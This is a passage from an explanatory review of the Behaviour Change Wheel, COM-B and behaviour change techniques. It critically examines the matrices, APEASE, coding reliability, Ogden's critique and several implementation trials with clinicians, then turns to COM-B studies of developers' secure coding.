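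| Enablement | Increasing means or reducing barriers in ways the other functions don't cover | Give doctors regular support from a smoking specialist |

Some of these words have a narrower or broader meaning here than in everyday speech. Education gives people knowledge, while training gives them skill through practice and feedback. A lecture on how to raise the subject of smoking is education, even if the organisers call it a training day. Doctors who know what to say but say it clumsily need training.

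In *Achieving behaviour change*, a guide for the British government, West, Michie and colleagues (2020) count any unattractive outcome as coercion, including a higher price or other people's disapproval, so coercion does not require force. They also include denying people something desirable, which brings coercion close to incentivisation. Offering doctors a bonus for giving advice is an incentive, but withholding the same bonus from those who don't give it is coercion. The sums may be identical, so the difference is in what doctors expect to happen. Restriction works through rules about what people may do, but a rule with a fine attached also involves coercion.

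Environmental restructuring changes a person's surroundings, whereas enablement often gives the person support or some other means of acting. The boundary is hard to draw because enablement also covers increases in opportunity that go beyond environmental restructuring. Examples of enablement include medication, surgery, artificial limbs and help with giving up smoking. Michie and colleagues could find no English word for what they meant, and the 2020 guide calls the category heterogeneous. Enablement is largely a category for leftovers, which fits poorly with the requirement that categories be coherent.

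### The matrix from components to functions

The matrix shows which functions might change each COM-B component. Ticks mark the 21 links in the 2011 paper, and "2014" marks three more that Michie, Atkins and West added in their guide to the BCW.

| Function | Physical capability | Psychological capability | Physical opportunity | Social opportunity | Reflective motivation | Automatic motivation |
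|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Persuasion | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Incentivisation | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Coercion | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Training | ✓ | ✓ | 2014 | | | 2014 |
| Restriction | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Environmental restructuring | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Modelling | | | | 2014 | | ✓ |
| Enablement | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |

Michie and colleagues based the links on a theory of motivation from West's 2006 book on addiction. They explain only the links for coercion, as an example. A threatened penalty can change reflective motivation because people consider it when weighing their options, and automatic motivation because they come to associate the behaviour with unpleasant feelings. The definitions suggest reasons for most of the other links.

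Practice improves capability by building physical and mental skills, and education improves it by supplying knowledge. Enablement can mean providing an artificial limb for someone who lacks physical capability, or medication for someone with a cognitive impairment.

Environmental restructuring can create opportunity by adding equipment or changing who works together, and enablement can do so by supplying resources or social support. Restriction can help a wanted behaviour by removing opportunities for competing ones. Modelling affects social opportunity because an action looks more normal when people see others do it. The link from training to physical opportunity is the hardest to explain, because training changes a person and opportunity lies outside the person. A doctor who learns to run shorter consultations may gain time for smoking advice, but the gain comes through better skills.

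Education and persuasion can act on reflective motivation by changing what people think of an action, and incentives and penalties change what they expect from it. Incentives and penalties can also influence automatic motivation by building associations, and persuasion can do so by working directly on feelings. Repeated practice can form habits, new surroundings can provide cues, and people tend to imitate what they see. Enablement can also act on automatic motivation, for example when medication reduces a smoker's craving.

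The blank cells are also judgements, and some are debatable. For example, modelling has no link to reflective motivation, although its definition includes giving people an example to aspire to, and aspiring seems reflective.

### What the matrix leaves open

The intervention functions permitted for a barrier depend on how the barrier is classified. Michie and colleagues classed the lack of cues for smoking advice as a problem of automatic motivation, for which the current matrix permits seven of the nine functions, all except education and restriction. However, Atkins and Michie list "triggers" under physical opportunity, and the preview of COM-B 2.0 puts reminders there. If the missing cue belongs under physical opportunity, persuasion, incentivisation, coercion and modelling are no longer permitted, but restriction is.

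Environmental restructuring is on both lists, and it is the obvious choice because a prompt would supply what is missing. But the matrix does not rank it above the other options. A tick means that a function could plausibly change something within a component, and all ticks count equally. Paying doctors might strengthen their automatic motivation without reminding them to give the advice. To choose between a prompt and payment, a designer has to go back to the particular barrier, because the matrix lists only broader categories.

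The 2020 guide calls its simplified version of the matrix "indicative" and says that it may not cover every eventuality. *Developing a low back pain guideline implementation programme*, which describes a programme for physiotherapists and chiropractors, goes further and says that training will "likely be effective" if the barrier is a lack of physical capability. The matrix doesn't justify that prediction, because no experiment tested its 24 links before they were included, and training based on a sound link can still be poor. Training can also be chosen because of a wrong diagnosis. West and colleagues give the example of children who cross roads dangerously for some reason other than lack of skill. Training them in road-crossing skills would not make them safer.

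The matrix is more useful for noticing what a set of interventions has neglected. Researchers at Public Health England and University College London used it to examine national efforts to reduce urinary infections caused by catheters. They reviewed research on why hospital staff insert catheters and leave them in, then classified the existing interventions by function. Nearly all of the interventions tried to increase knowledge, but the most important influences involved motivation and opportunity, such as convenience, pressure from colleagues and lack of time. The researchers suggested adding persuasion, modelling and environmental restructuring. Their analysis shows that another leaflet would be unlikely to help much, though not that any of these additions would reduce infections.

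### Seven policy categories

In the BCW, a policy is something a responsible authority does to make an intervention happen. If the intervention is to make drinking more expensive, a government could raise the tax on alcohol. The table combines the definitions with the links from Michie and colleagues' second matrix.

| Policy category | What the authority does | Functions it can support |
|---|---|---|
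| Communication and marketing | Uses print, broadcast, telephone or electronic media | Education, persuasion, incentivisation, coercion, modelling |
| Guidelines | Issues documents that recommend or require a practice | All except modelling |
| Fiscal measures | Uses the tax system to raise or lower a cost | Incentivisation, coercion, training, environmental restructuring, enablement |
| Regulation | Sets rules or principles of behaviour or practice | All except modelling |
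| Legislation | Makes or changes laws | All except modelling |
| Environmental and social planning | Designs or controls the physical or social surroundings | Environmental restructuring, enablement |
| Service provision | Delivers a service | All except restriction and environmental restructuring |

This matrix narrows the choice even less than the first, because it permits 43 of the 63 possible combinations. For an on-screen prompt, the options are guidelines, fiscal measures, regulation, legislation, and environmental and social planning. A health authority could recommend the prompt in its guidance on medical records, or require every supplier of medical software to include it. The matrix excludes service provision, even though a health service that supplied practices with software would be a natural source of the prompt.

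Choosing a policy also means that more people have to change their behaviour. A software company must add the prompt, and each practice must switch it on. Atkins and Michie note that an intervention usually depends on the behaviour of the people who deliver it, so the designer may have to analyse their barriers too.

The categories suit governments best. An AI company can't pass laws or levy taxes, but it can write guidelines, set internal rules and run a testing service for its teams. West and colleagues recommend guidelines when people need to learn what to do and why, and there is little resistance. By that standard, guidelines alone are a poor way to close a know-do gap, because practitioners already know what to do.

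Like the functions, the policy categories can be used to find gaps. Researchers classified 115 British government actions relevant to obesity in young children, placing some in more than one category. Guidelines appeared 87 times, legislation 12 times and fiscal measures once. Most of the commonly used policies were meant to help families make healthier choices, and few changed the surroundings in which families made them.

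### From functions to techniques

An intervention function such as environmental restructuring is only a type of intervention, so a designer also has to specify its active ingredients, which psychologists call behaviour change techniques (BCTs). Examples include setting a goal, recording one's own behaviour, and adding a prompt. Each function can involve many techniques, some of which can also serve other functions.

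In 2011, researchers had reliable lists of techniques for only five of the nine functions. The lists came from programmes that helped people to exercise, eat better or stop smoking, and they didn't cover coercion, restriction, environmental restructuring or modelling. The broader taxonomy that followed has 93 techniques in 16 groups. In *Behaviour change techniques*, Michie, Wood and colleagues (2015) report five studies in which they developed and tested it. They consulted 41 international experts, and 36 people sorted the techniques into groups. They trained 161 people to use the taxonomy, then tested how consistently trained coders recognised the techniques in written descriptions of interventions.

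For the missing cue, the relevant technique is "prompts/cues", which means introducing a signal that will normally appear at the time and place of the action. A prompt is a standard example of the intervention function "environmental restructuring", but it doesn't count as the similarly named technique "restructuring the physical environment", because the taxonomy explicitly excludes prompts from that technique.

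Corker, Marques and Johnston (2022), in *Behaviour change techniques taxonomy v1*, concluded from feedback on the taxonomy that it also needed more precise definitions and a better structure. They proposed an ontology, which, unlike a flat list, would record how the techniques relate to one another, for example that a social reward is one kind of reward. The finished ontology, published in 2023, has 281 techniques, about three times as many as the taxonomy. This allows finer descriptions but makes choosing a technique harder.

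### Matching techniques to domains

A designer who has used the TDF can go directly from a domain to techniques. Most theories of behaviour give little help with this step. Atlas of Science's *What does it take to change your behaviour* points out that they may identify confidence or knowledge as important without specifying which technique would increase it. Researchers have therefore compiled lists that match domains to techniques. The table shows some typical matches, with invented examples for smoking advice.

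| Technique | TDF domain | Example for GPs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts/cues | Environmental context and resources | A message appears when the doctor opens a smoker's record |
| Instruction on how to perform the behaviour | Knowledge; skills | A colleague explains how to give the advice in 30 seconds |
| Behavioural practice/rehearsal | Skills | The doctor practises with an actor |
| Self-monitoring of behaviour | Behavioural regulation | The doctor keeps a tally of smokers advised |
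| Information about others' approval | Social influences | Patients report that they welcome the advice |
| Social reward | Reinforcement; social influences | The practice manager congratulates doctors who give the advice |

Some matches come from expert judgement. *From Theory to Intervention* (2008) describes an early attempt to link techniques to the influences on behaviour they could change. In later studies, larger groups of experts rated possible links between techniques and "mechanisms of action", the processes through which a technique changes behaviour. The list of mechanisms used in these studies includes all 14 TDF domains.

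Other matches come from published interventions. Researchers collected the reasons that designers had given for their techniques and counted how often each technique and mechanism appeared together. These counts mostly record what the designers believed, so they are not much stronger evidence than the judgement of an expert panel. If 50 teams add prompts to address forgetfulness, the link will look strong even if none of them checked whether people forgot less. The researchers call the links hypothesised and say they still need testing. The experts and the designers have often read the same theories, so agreement between the two sources is also less reassuring than it seems.

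Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that gives two groups the same programme but adds the technique for only one. The researchers would measure whether the mechanism changed and whether the behaviour followed. To test the GP's prompt, they could record how often doctors remembered that a patient smoked as well as how often they gave the advice.

### Choosing with APEASE

The matrices and lists of matches leave many options, and the 2014 guide provides six criteria for choosing among them: affordability, practicability, effectiveness, acceptability, side effects and equity (APEASE). Designers can apply these at any stage, from choosing a target behaviour to judging a finished programme. The table compares two ways of getting GPs to advise smokers. Its judgements are illustrative, apart from the evidence on payments.

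| Criterion | On-screen prompt | Payment for each smoker advised |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability: does it fit the budget? | Cheap once the software includes it | Costs rise with every patient |
| Practicability: can people deliver it at the intended scale? | Software companies must cooperate | Somebody must check that doctors gave the advice |
| Effectiveness: does it work, and is it worth the cost? | Supplies the cue, but doctors may click past it | Supplies a reward but no cue, and earlier payments disappointed |
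| Acceptability: will those affected accept it? | Doctors may resent another interruption | Patients may distrust advice that earns the doctor money |
| Side effects: what else might it change? | Takes time from the patient's own concerns | Doctors may record advice they barely gave |
| Equity: who gains and who loses? | Misses smokers who rarely see a doctor | Misses the same smokers |

The evidence on payments comes from a study of British GPs, which Michie and colleagues cite as an example of an intervention that failed despite people's hopes for it. The study supports using a prompt here, though a different payment scheme might do better. The designer would then settle details such as how the message looks, whose authority it carries, and whether it appears at every visit or once a year.

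West and colleagues suggest dropping or changing any option that fails badly on one criterion, then rating the others numerically. Their example compares three ways of reducing harmful drinking. A minimum price for alcohol scores 4 out of 10 for acceptability and 6 for effectiveness, while a media campaign scores 7 for acceptability and 1 for effectiveness. These scores are rough judgements, and the minimum price even gets +6 for equity on a scale that ends at +5. Adding up the scores would treat one point of acceptability as equal to one point of effectiveness, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give each criterion.

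Six experts rated 23 options for improving a programme to help Londoners stop smoking. They agreed fairly well, and the discussion that followed produced three choices, including an up-to-date database of local services. These were practicable and affordable, but other options had greater potential impact. Choosing them may have been sensible, but it shows how APEASE can favour modest improvements over harder changes.

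The criteria also can't make up for missing evidence. When advisers used them to assess ten ways of increasing social distancing in Britain early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they gave the first five the same effectiveness rating, high if accompanied by other options. They had only three days, and may have been right about all five. But these ratings would have been little help to a government that could choose only one.

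### How reliably can people use the wheel?

Michie and colleagues tested whether different people would classify the same intervention in the same way. West and Michie separately coded the 24 parts of the English government's 2010 tobacco strategy and the 21 parts of official guidance on obesity. They agreed on 88% of the coding for tobacco and 79% for obesity, then discussed their differences and agreed on a standard coding. Two policy experts then coded the tobacco strategy. One, the official in charge of implementing it, matched the standard 85% of the time, and the other, a tobacco researcher, matched it 75% of the time.

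These are all raw percentages, which overstate reliability for the same reason as in interview coding: they count every function that both coders left out. Suppose that coders considered all nine functions for each part of a document, and each chose two on average. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 65% of the yes-or-no decisions. Kappa would give a less flattering picture:

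| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa under this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| West and Michie, tobacco | 88% | 0.65 |
| West and Michie, obesity | 79% | 0.39 |
| Government official and agreed coding | 85% | 0.57 |
| Tobacco researcher and agreed coding | 75% | 0.28 |

The true values depend on how many functions the coders chose. If each coder chose four, chance agreement would be about 51%, and the 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

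The 2008 attempt to map techniques shows the same effect in real data. For 53 definitions, two raters agreed on 74.7% of the cells in a grid, but 59.3 percentage points of that agreement came from cells both had left empty and only 15.4 from cells both had filled. They agreed on about 38% of the cells that at least one of them had filled. If each rater filled the same number of cells, kappa would be about 0.37.

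The test of the BCW had other limits. The first two coders had created the BCW, and they also set the standard for the other two. More importantly, all four were labelling existing interventions, whereas a designer has to start from a barrier and choose an intervention. Two designers who understood every definition could still choose different functions from the seven that the matrix permits for automatic motivation.

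### Ogden's objection and the replies

In 2016, the health psychologist Jane Ogden criticised COM-B, the BCW and the taxonomy of techniques in the journal *Health Psychology Review*. She accepted that describing interventions better makes them clearer and easier to repeat. But she saw the tools as an attempt to reduce variability in patients, theories and practice, and argued that this might be neither feasible nor desirable.

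Her argument about feasibility concerns the gaps between a written protocol and what a patient eventually does. For example, one doctor might respond to a prompt about smoking with a sympathetic question while another recites a warning, and two patients might react differently to the same question. A more precise protocol would not remove these differences. On desirability, Ogden argued that a discipline needs competing theories to stay healthy, and that practitioners who merely follow a system become technicians instead of professionals.

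The journal published five replies. Marie Johnston, who helped develop the taxonomy, defended the benefits of systematic methods and shared frameworks. Charles Abraham, another of its developers, argued that coding and mapping were useful, as did Peters and Kok (2016) in *All models are wrong, but some are useful*. Pedro Teixeira objected that Ogden had offered no clear alternative for improving interventions.

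Albarracin and Glasman (2016), in *Multidimensional targeting for tailoring*, agreed with Ogden that the field needs new ideas, since even optimistic reviews find only moderate effects. But they argued that a record of past techniques doesn't stop people inventing new ones, and makes it easier to recognise which ideas are new. They also pointed out that the BCW covers laws, prices and planning, which lie outside a practitioner's work with individual patients. This is a good answer for prompts, schedules and shared equipment, where the aim is to change the same condition for many people, but it doesn't help a practitioner decide what to say to an individual patient.

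To address that problem, Albarracin and Glasman proposed making the taxonomies more detailed. Researchers would study how a technique's effect varies with the behaviour, the population, the person delivering it and the setting. They argued that differences between patients look random only until researchers measure their causes. As an example, they used their own data on HIV prevention to calculate an index of how strongly each factor was related to differences in results between studies. The expertise of the person delivering the programme scored 1.51, higher than nine of the ten techniques they examined.

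That finding suggests that researchers can study some of the variability Ogden described, but also that a list of techniques omits much of what matters. Studying all of that variability would take an enormous amount of data. If each of the five dimensions had only three options, there would be 243 combinations, about twice the 122 evaluations in a review of diet and exercise programmes that Albarracin and Glasman cite. Ogden was probably right that no system will soon predict how an individual patient responds. That is a reason to expect less from the tools, but interventions are still worth describing carefully.

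Her argument about professional status is weaker. Following a system may make psychologists' work less interesting or less respected, but patients would still benefit if the system produced better results. The same applies to engineers, who might dislike a checklist that catches their mistakes.

Ogden welcomed the debate but kept her position. She replied that the commentaries had exposed three tensions in health psychology that remained central to the question of systematisation. Her title summarised them as theories, timing and choice of audience. Some later users of the taxonomy have taken her warning seriously. In *Investigating which behaviour change techniques work for whom in which contexts*, Armitage and colleagues (2020) kept the taxonomy but recognised the need to stop such lists from stifling creativity.

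Neither side had much evidence from finished interventions. A year before the exchange, Atkins and Michie had acknowledged that the BCW and the taxonomy were still fairly new and that there were few examples of effective interventions developed with them.

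## Trials of interventions designed with these tools for clinicians

Nearly all trials of interventions designed with the TDF or the BCW compare them only with doing almost nothing, such as posting a guideline. These trials can show whether an intervention changes what clinicians do. To find out whether the tools helped, researchers have to compare it with an intervention designed without them, for example by common sense.

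### Back pain in Australian general practice

X-rays seldom help people with acute low back pain, but over a quarter of Australians with the condition were having one. *Evaluation of a Theory-Informed Implementation Intervention* (French, McKenzie and colleagues, 2013) reports IMPLEMENT, a trial of an intervention to get GPs in the state of Victoria to order fewer X-rays for these patients and advise them to stay active. The researchers held focus groups with 42 GPs, used the TDF to identify barriers and chose techniques to match. The intervention consisted of two three-hour workshops with lectures, group discussion, role play and action planning.

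French and colleagues invited all 1,688 practices in the state, and 92 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 45 practices (59 GPs) to be offered the workshops and 47 (53 GPs) to receive only a printed guideline. They had planned to study 2,300 patients, but the GPs recruited just 29. The GPs had intended to ask patients to take part but forgot. The researchers relied instead on written cases and national insurance records of scans. The table shows the results after 12 months.

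| Outcome | Workshops | Guideline only | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases: no X-ray | 83% | 68% | Odds ratio 1.76 (1.01 to 3.05) |
| Written cases: no scan of any kind | 78% | 56% | Odds ratio 2.36 (1.48 to 3.79) |
| Written cases: advice to continue normal activities | 80% | 51% | Odds ratio 4.49 (1.90 to 10.60) |
| Real practice: X-rays and CT scans per 1,000 patients | 14.4 | 16.8 | Rate ratio 0.87 (0.68 to 1.10) |

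A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and the interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The workshops improved the GPs' answers to written cases. In real practice, the data fit anything from a 32% fall in scans to a 10% rise, so the trial does not settle whether the workshops changed what GPs did. The insurance records also included scans for chronic pain and suspected fractures, which could have hidden part of a real fall in scans for acute pain.

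The improvement on written cases deserves little weight, because clinicians can answer a written case correctly and still act differently with a patient, as many of the Indian providers did. The GPs in French and colleagues' trial had also spent up to six hours learning what the guideline recommends, and may have given the answers they knew the researchers wanted.

If scanning really did not change, the intervention could have failed at several points. Only 36 of the 59 GPs attended both workshops, and the main reason the others gave was lack of time. The researchers sent everyone a DVD of the lectures, without the practice sessions, but only six of the GPs who missed the workshops said they had watched it.

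The workshops also changed beliefs only slightly. GPs in the workshop group expected to X-ray 0.8 fewer of their next ten patients than the other GPs did, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how much social pressure they felt or how much control they thought they had over the decision. Intentions had little room to improve, because even GPs with only the guideline expected to manage 8.6 of their next ten patients without an X-ray. None of the ten techniques that French and colleagues list changed anything in the consulting room, where GPs decide whether to order a scan.

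The results for advice to stay active are harder to explain. In the written cases, the workshops had their largest effect on this advice, yet the groups did not clearly differ on any of the questions about their knowledge, attitudes or intentions in giving it. One possible reason is that GPs had understood "stay active" in different ways. In the workshops, some took it to mean going for a swim and others specific back exercises. The workshops may have taught them that the guideline meant carrying on as normal, which counted as the correct answer. GPs in the workshop group were also less inclined to believe that activity makes back pain worse, by 2.4 points on a 24-point scale.

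### Head injuries in emergency departments

A later Australian trial measured practice directly. Bosch, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a targeted, theory-informed implementation intervention*, tried to change three parts of how emergency staff care for adults with mild head injuries. Staff were to test patients for post-traumatic amnesia, a state of confusion and memory loss, and repeat the test until the patient got a perfect score. They were also to use set criteria to decide who needed a CT scan, and to give patients written information when they went home.

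The researchers first interviewed staff about barriers, using the TDF alongside a model of how innovations spread through organisations. Their intervention began with an hour-long meeting of key people in each department. The department's director then named respected nurses and doctors, who attended a day of training and spent three months teaching their colleagues. The researchers supplied presentations, test forms, scanning rules and patient booklets. Fourteen departments received the intervention, and 17 received only the guideline. Auditors who did not know each department's group then checked the records of 1,943 patients treated over two months.

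| Behaviour | Intervention | Guideline only | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the amnesia test properly | 13% | 1% | 20.1 (6.8 to 59.3) |
| Scanned a patient who had a recorded risk factor | 72% | 68% | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| Gave written information at discharge | 20% | 19% | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.8) |

The odds ratio of 20 looks so large because hardly anyone did the test properly without the intervention. After adjustment for differences between the groups, proper testing increased by 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 19. The intervention changed what staff did, but they still failed to test 87% of patients properly.

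The same trainers taught all three behaviours to the same staff, so the differences in the results are informative. Staff were already scanning most patients who had a risk factor, which left less room for improvement. That does not explain the result for written information, because four out of five patients still went home without it. The researchers had supplied booklets in several languages, so either the booklets did not reach the staff who discharged patients or something else stopped those staff from handing them out.

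The intervention had no clear benefit for patients. Among the 343 interviewed, anxiety was 0.52 points lower in the intervention group on a 21-point scale (interval from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher). More patients in the intervention group returned to the hospital within a month because of the injury (4.4% against 2.4%), but Bosch and colleagues consider the clinical importance of this difference uncertain.

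### Alcohol screening in Portugal

The largest change in behaviour comes from a trial that used both the BCW and the TDF. Rosário, Vasiljevic and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a theory-driven program to implement alcohol screening and brief interventions*, wanted primary care staff to use a standard questionnaire to ask patients about their drinking, and to briefly advise those who drank too much. They identified 27 barriers, which covered all 14 TDF domains, and chose 29 techniques to address them.

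The trial included 12 practices randomly selected from one region, where 222 doctors, nurses and receptionists agreed to take part. Staff at six practices received 30 hours of training over 12 weeks, followed by support meetings every two months. Staff at the other six received the national guidelines and a promise of the same training after the trial. Over a year, the trained practices screened 21.7% of eligible patients, compared with 0.16% at the other six (P = 0.003).

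Rosário and colleagues report this as a 136-fold difference, but its size reflects how little the control group screened more than how well the training worked. They had expected the waiting practices to screen about 10% of patients. They acknowledge that staff who knew training was coming may have put off screening until then. Staff also recorded screening on paper forms, so the count left out any patient whose doctor asked about drinking without using the form. Even so, the trained practices screened more than 8,000 people, and they would very likely have screened far fewer without the programme.

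The training did not clearly make staff more likely to advise the heavy drinkers they found. Trained staff advised 257 out of 300, and staff at the waiting practices advised 7 out of 11, which is too few patients for a useful comparison. Because trained staff found many more heavy drinkers, they advised 0.69% of all patients, compared with 0.02% at the waiting practices.

The programme also failed to change who did the screening. Receptionists were supposed to hand out the questionnaire when patients arrived, leaving the doctor or nurse to check the score. Only one of the six trained practices did this throughout, and it screened 60.2% of its patients, compared with an average of 15.7% in the other five. One practice could differ from the rest for many reasons, and the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.083). However, an American trial that Rosário and colleagues cite also found more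 screening in the group where medical assistants took part (50.9%) than in the group where doctors did it themselves (9.2%).

The trial shows that an intensive programme designed with these tools can change practice, but it does not show that the tools made the difference. Earlier programmes provided two to nine hours of training, so this programme's extra hours might explain its better result. ODHIN, a trial of alcohol screening in five European countries, is a closer comparison. Its protocol, *Implementing training and support, financial reimbursement, and referral*, also matches remedies to barriers, with training for lack of knowledge and motivation, payment for lack of time, and online counselling to reduce the workload. According to Rosário and colleagues, practices in ODHIN screened 5.5% of patients after training and support, and 17.6% when the practices were also paid. The Portuguese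 practices did slightly better than the paid ODHIN practices without receiving payment, but in another country, over a longer period and with much more training.

### What the pooled evidence adds

A 2015 Cochrane review led by Richard Baker covered interventions of this general kind, tailored to barriers identified among health professionals. It included 32 studies, 15 of which had enough data to combine. The pooled odds ratio was 1.56, with an interval from 1.27 to 1.93. If 30% of clinicians would otherwise follow a recommendation, this effect would raise that to about 40%.

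This is good evidence that tailored interventions can work, and that their effects tend to be small or moderate. But many of the designers had not used the TDF or the BCW, and the studies often compared tailored interventions with no intervention or with a posted guideline. A well-run, untailored programme might also have worked better than a posted guideline.

The evidence on whether theory improves an intervention is less favourable. French and colleagues reported in 2013 that some reviews had linked the use of theory to larger effects, while others had found little or no association, or a negative one. In 2014, a meta-analysis led by Andrew Prestwich examined 190 interventions to improve diet or exercise. Those based on either of two popular theories were no more effective than those that reported no theory. Most interventions that named a theory had not linked all their techniques to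 it.

These comparisons are weakened because the designers were not randomly assigned to use theory. Teams that use theory may also have more money, choose harder problems or report results more honestly, and any of these could make theory look better or worse than it is. The interventions in Prestwich's analysis were also aimed at people changing their own habits, whereas clinicians work to schedules and rules set by others.

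### Theory against intuition in seven hospital networks

Researchers in Australia made the missing comparison directly in a trial called the Hide and Seek Project. The trial concerned Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers. Steinberg, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *A clinical implementation trial to inform successful genomic medicine strategies in practice* that the syndrome causes 3 to 5% of colorectal cancers and that guidelines have long recommended testing every colorectal tumour for signs of it. Hospitals often fail to complete the tests or to refer patients to a genetics service.

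According to the trial's protocol, *Comparing theory and non-theory based implementation approaches to improving referral practices*, the two groups of hospitals were to follow the same steps, but only one group would use theory to find barriers and design solutions. At every hospital network, an appointed staff member checked past cases, assembled a team from the departments involved, and led it in identifying barriers and choosing solutions. Teams at four networks used the TDF and matching behaviour change techniques, while teams at the other three relied on their own judgement. An eighth network withdrew early. The main outcome was the share of patients who received all the tests and referrals appropriate to their risk.

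In *Improving Lynch syndrome detection*, Morrow (2024) concludes from the trial's results and 18 interviews that theory-based solutions "may better support" detection. The caution is justified because the hospitals had too few patients to be formally analysed individually, and one of the four theory-based networks never implemented any solution. Some of that network's ideas, such as hiring nurse coordinators, needed more money than the project had. The paper with the main clinical results was still under review when Morrow's appeared.

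Interviewees had mixed views of what the TDF contributed. Everyone interviewed at the theory-based networks found it useful for understanding barriers, and some thought it gave clinicians more confidence in the solutions. Others found it abstract or slow. One project leader recalled a senior colleague's impatience: "We're surgeons. If there's a problem, find a solution, act on it." Another thought the team could have found the same solutions without much of the theory.

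People in both groups valued the steps common to both, especially mapping a patient's route from tumour test to referral. A geneticist at one hospital in the theory-based group said that nobody there had known the whole process before. The teams that relied on judgement had therefore also investigated local practice carefully, rather than just picking an idea that seemed good at the time. If they did as well as the others, that would suggest that the TDF adds little to such an investigation, but not that the investigation was unnecessary.

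### Why this comparison is rare

Comparing two design methods requires many interventions. IMPLEMENT included 92 practices, but all the GPs offered workshops were offered the same ones, so the trial tested only one intervention designed with the TDF. The quality of those workshops may have depended on the designers' skill as well as the framework. To separate the two effects, researchers need several teams using each method. The Hide and Seek Project had only seven teams, so when one implemented nothing, the theory-based group lost a quarter of its evidence, which recruiting more patients at each hospital could not have replaced.

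A posted guideline is a much easier comparator to beat, and researchers continue to choose it. *Improving adherence to acute low back pain guideline recommendations* describes the ALIGN trial, which compared a training event and individual visits for chiropractors and physiotherapists with sending them a guideline. This is a sensible comparison for a health service that currently just sends out guidelines. But the intervention group also gets more attention, teaching and reminders that somebody cares about the problem. Any of these might change their behaviour, whatever method the designers used.

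Many studies also stop before they have an intervention to test. In *General practice chlamydia testing*, Asad, Sturrock and colleagues (2025) talked to 75 staff at English general practices about why they seldom offer young people a chlamydia test. The researchers used COM-B to sort the barriers and the BCW to sort the suggested remedies, such as computer reminders and payments. The paper ends with recommendations, including computer reminders, which some of the staff already doubted because they had learned to ignore them.

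Papers of this kind can make the tools look better supported than they are. Asad and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to increase testing may have failed because they lacked theory, but one of the earlier chlamydia trials they cite tested an intervention based on the theory of planned behaviour. They also cite the Portuguese trial to show that the BCW can work, although that trial had no comparison group given training of similar length designed in another way.

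### Do the failures teach anything?

Johnston (2021), in *Progress in conducting and reporting behaviour change intervention studies*, argues that standard names for techniques allow other researchers to repeat an intervention, combine it with similar ones in a review, and avoid repeating one that failed. This defence of the tools does not depend on showing better results. In one of Johnston's own early trials, from the 1970s, some patients moved to one of two community hospitals after surgery. Those at one hospital did better than patients who stayed in the main hospital, while those at the other did worse. Readers could not tell why, because the published report gave so little detail about what each hospital did.

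By that standard, IMPLEMENT was informative, though its results were disappointing. French and colleagues named their techniques, published their questionnaire and measured the beliefs they were trying to change. Another team can see that the workshops hardly affected GPs' sense of social pressure, and could try something else. But they cannot tell from the list of techniques whether better attendance would have reduced scanning, or whether the records were too crude to show a reduction.

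The vocabulary is less useful for the other two trials. In the emergency departments, it can describe how the researchers promoted the amnesia test and the booklets, but not why staff took up only one of them. In Portugal, the programme combined 29 techniques, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The most useful clue there was that a receptionist handed out the questionnaires. The AACTT scheme for specifying behaviours would record who performs the behaviour, but a list of techniques might not.

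To learn which parts of an intervention work, researchers have to vary them separately. Johnston describes a trial that did this with dentists, testing rewards and education alone and together. Rewards improved the dentists' care of children's teeth, but education brought no improvement, either alone or when added to rewards. The researchers could tell this from the trial's design, regardless of what they called the two components.

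Trials that test every combination of components quickly become large. ODHIN needed eight groups for three components, and the ten techniques in IMPLEMENT would need 1,024. Johnston therefore points to designs that test only some of the combinations. For alcohol screening, a practical start would be to give every practice the same training and randomly choose which ones have receptionists hand out the questionnaire.

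## What studies of software developers and AI practitioners have found

Most of what researchers know about why people who build software skip safety techniques comes from asking them. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, of which 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can identify the barriers practitioners notice, but they can't show whether removing a barrier would change what practitioners do.

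### Thirty-three drivers of secure coding

The most direct application of COM-B to software developers concerns security, not AI. Developers can get free guidelines, courses and scanning tools, yet many still write code that attackers can exploit. To find out what would have to change, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, interviewed 28 practitioners from 25 companies for about an hour each. They recruited 19 engineers through their own contacts and found nine security specialists on LinkedIn.

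The researchers used COM-B as their diagnostic tool, asking about capability, opportunity and motivation. They also asked about self-efficacy and response efficacy, the belief that an action will reduce a threat. Two researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes, and a behavioural psychologist checked how they had matched the themes to COM-B. Twelve interviewees later commented on the results. The researchers identified 33 "drivers", things that need to happen or change before developers adopt security practices, in seven categories.

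| Category | Drivers | Driver that most interviewees raised | Interviewees (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a security culture in the organisation | 7 | Awareness of how colleagues and other professionals treat security | 28 |
| Making adoption easier for developers | 4 | Shaping developers' attitudes to security | 18 |
| Understanding risks, benefits and trade-offs | 4 | Awareness of risks and past incidents | 26 |
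| Giving information about the context | 4 | Agreement on what counts as "good enough" security | 23 |
| Justifying tools and restrictions | 2 | Awareness of how developers see the restrictions | 19 |
| Supporting developers as they write code | 4 | Less effort to learn or apply security | 27 |
| Helping developers acquire security skills | 8 | Non-technical skills, such as communication | 28 |

Larios-Vargas and colleagues adapted COM-B to secure coding. Physical capability matters little there, so they replaced it with technical capability, such as being able to apply a security patch, and non-technical capability, such as being able to discuss an incident with everyone involved. They also renamed physical opportunity "technical opportunity", but it still covers time, tools and money.

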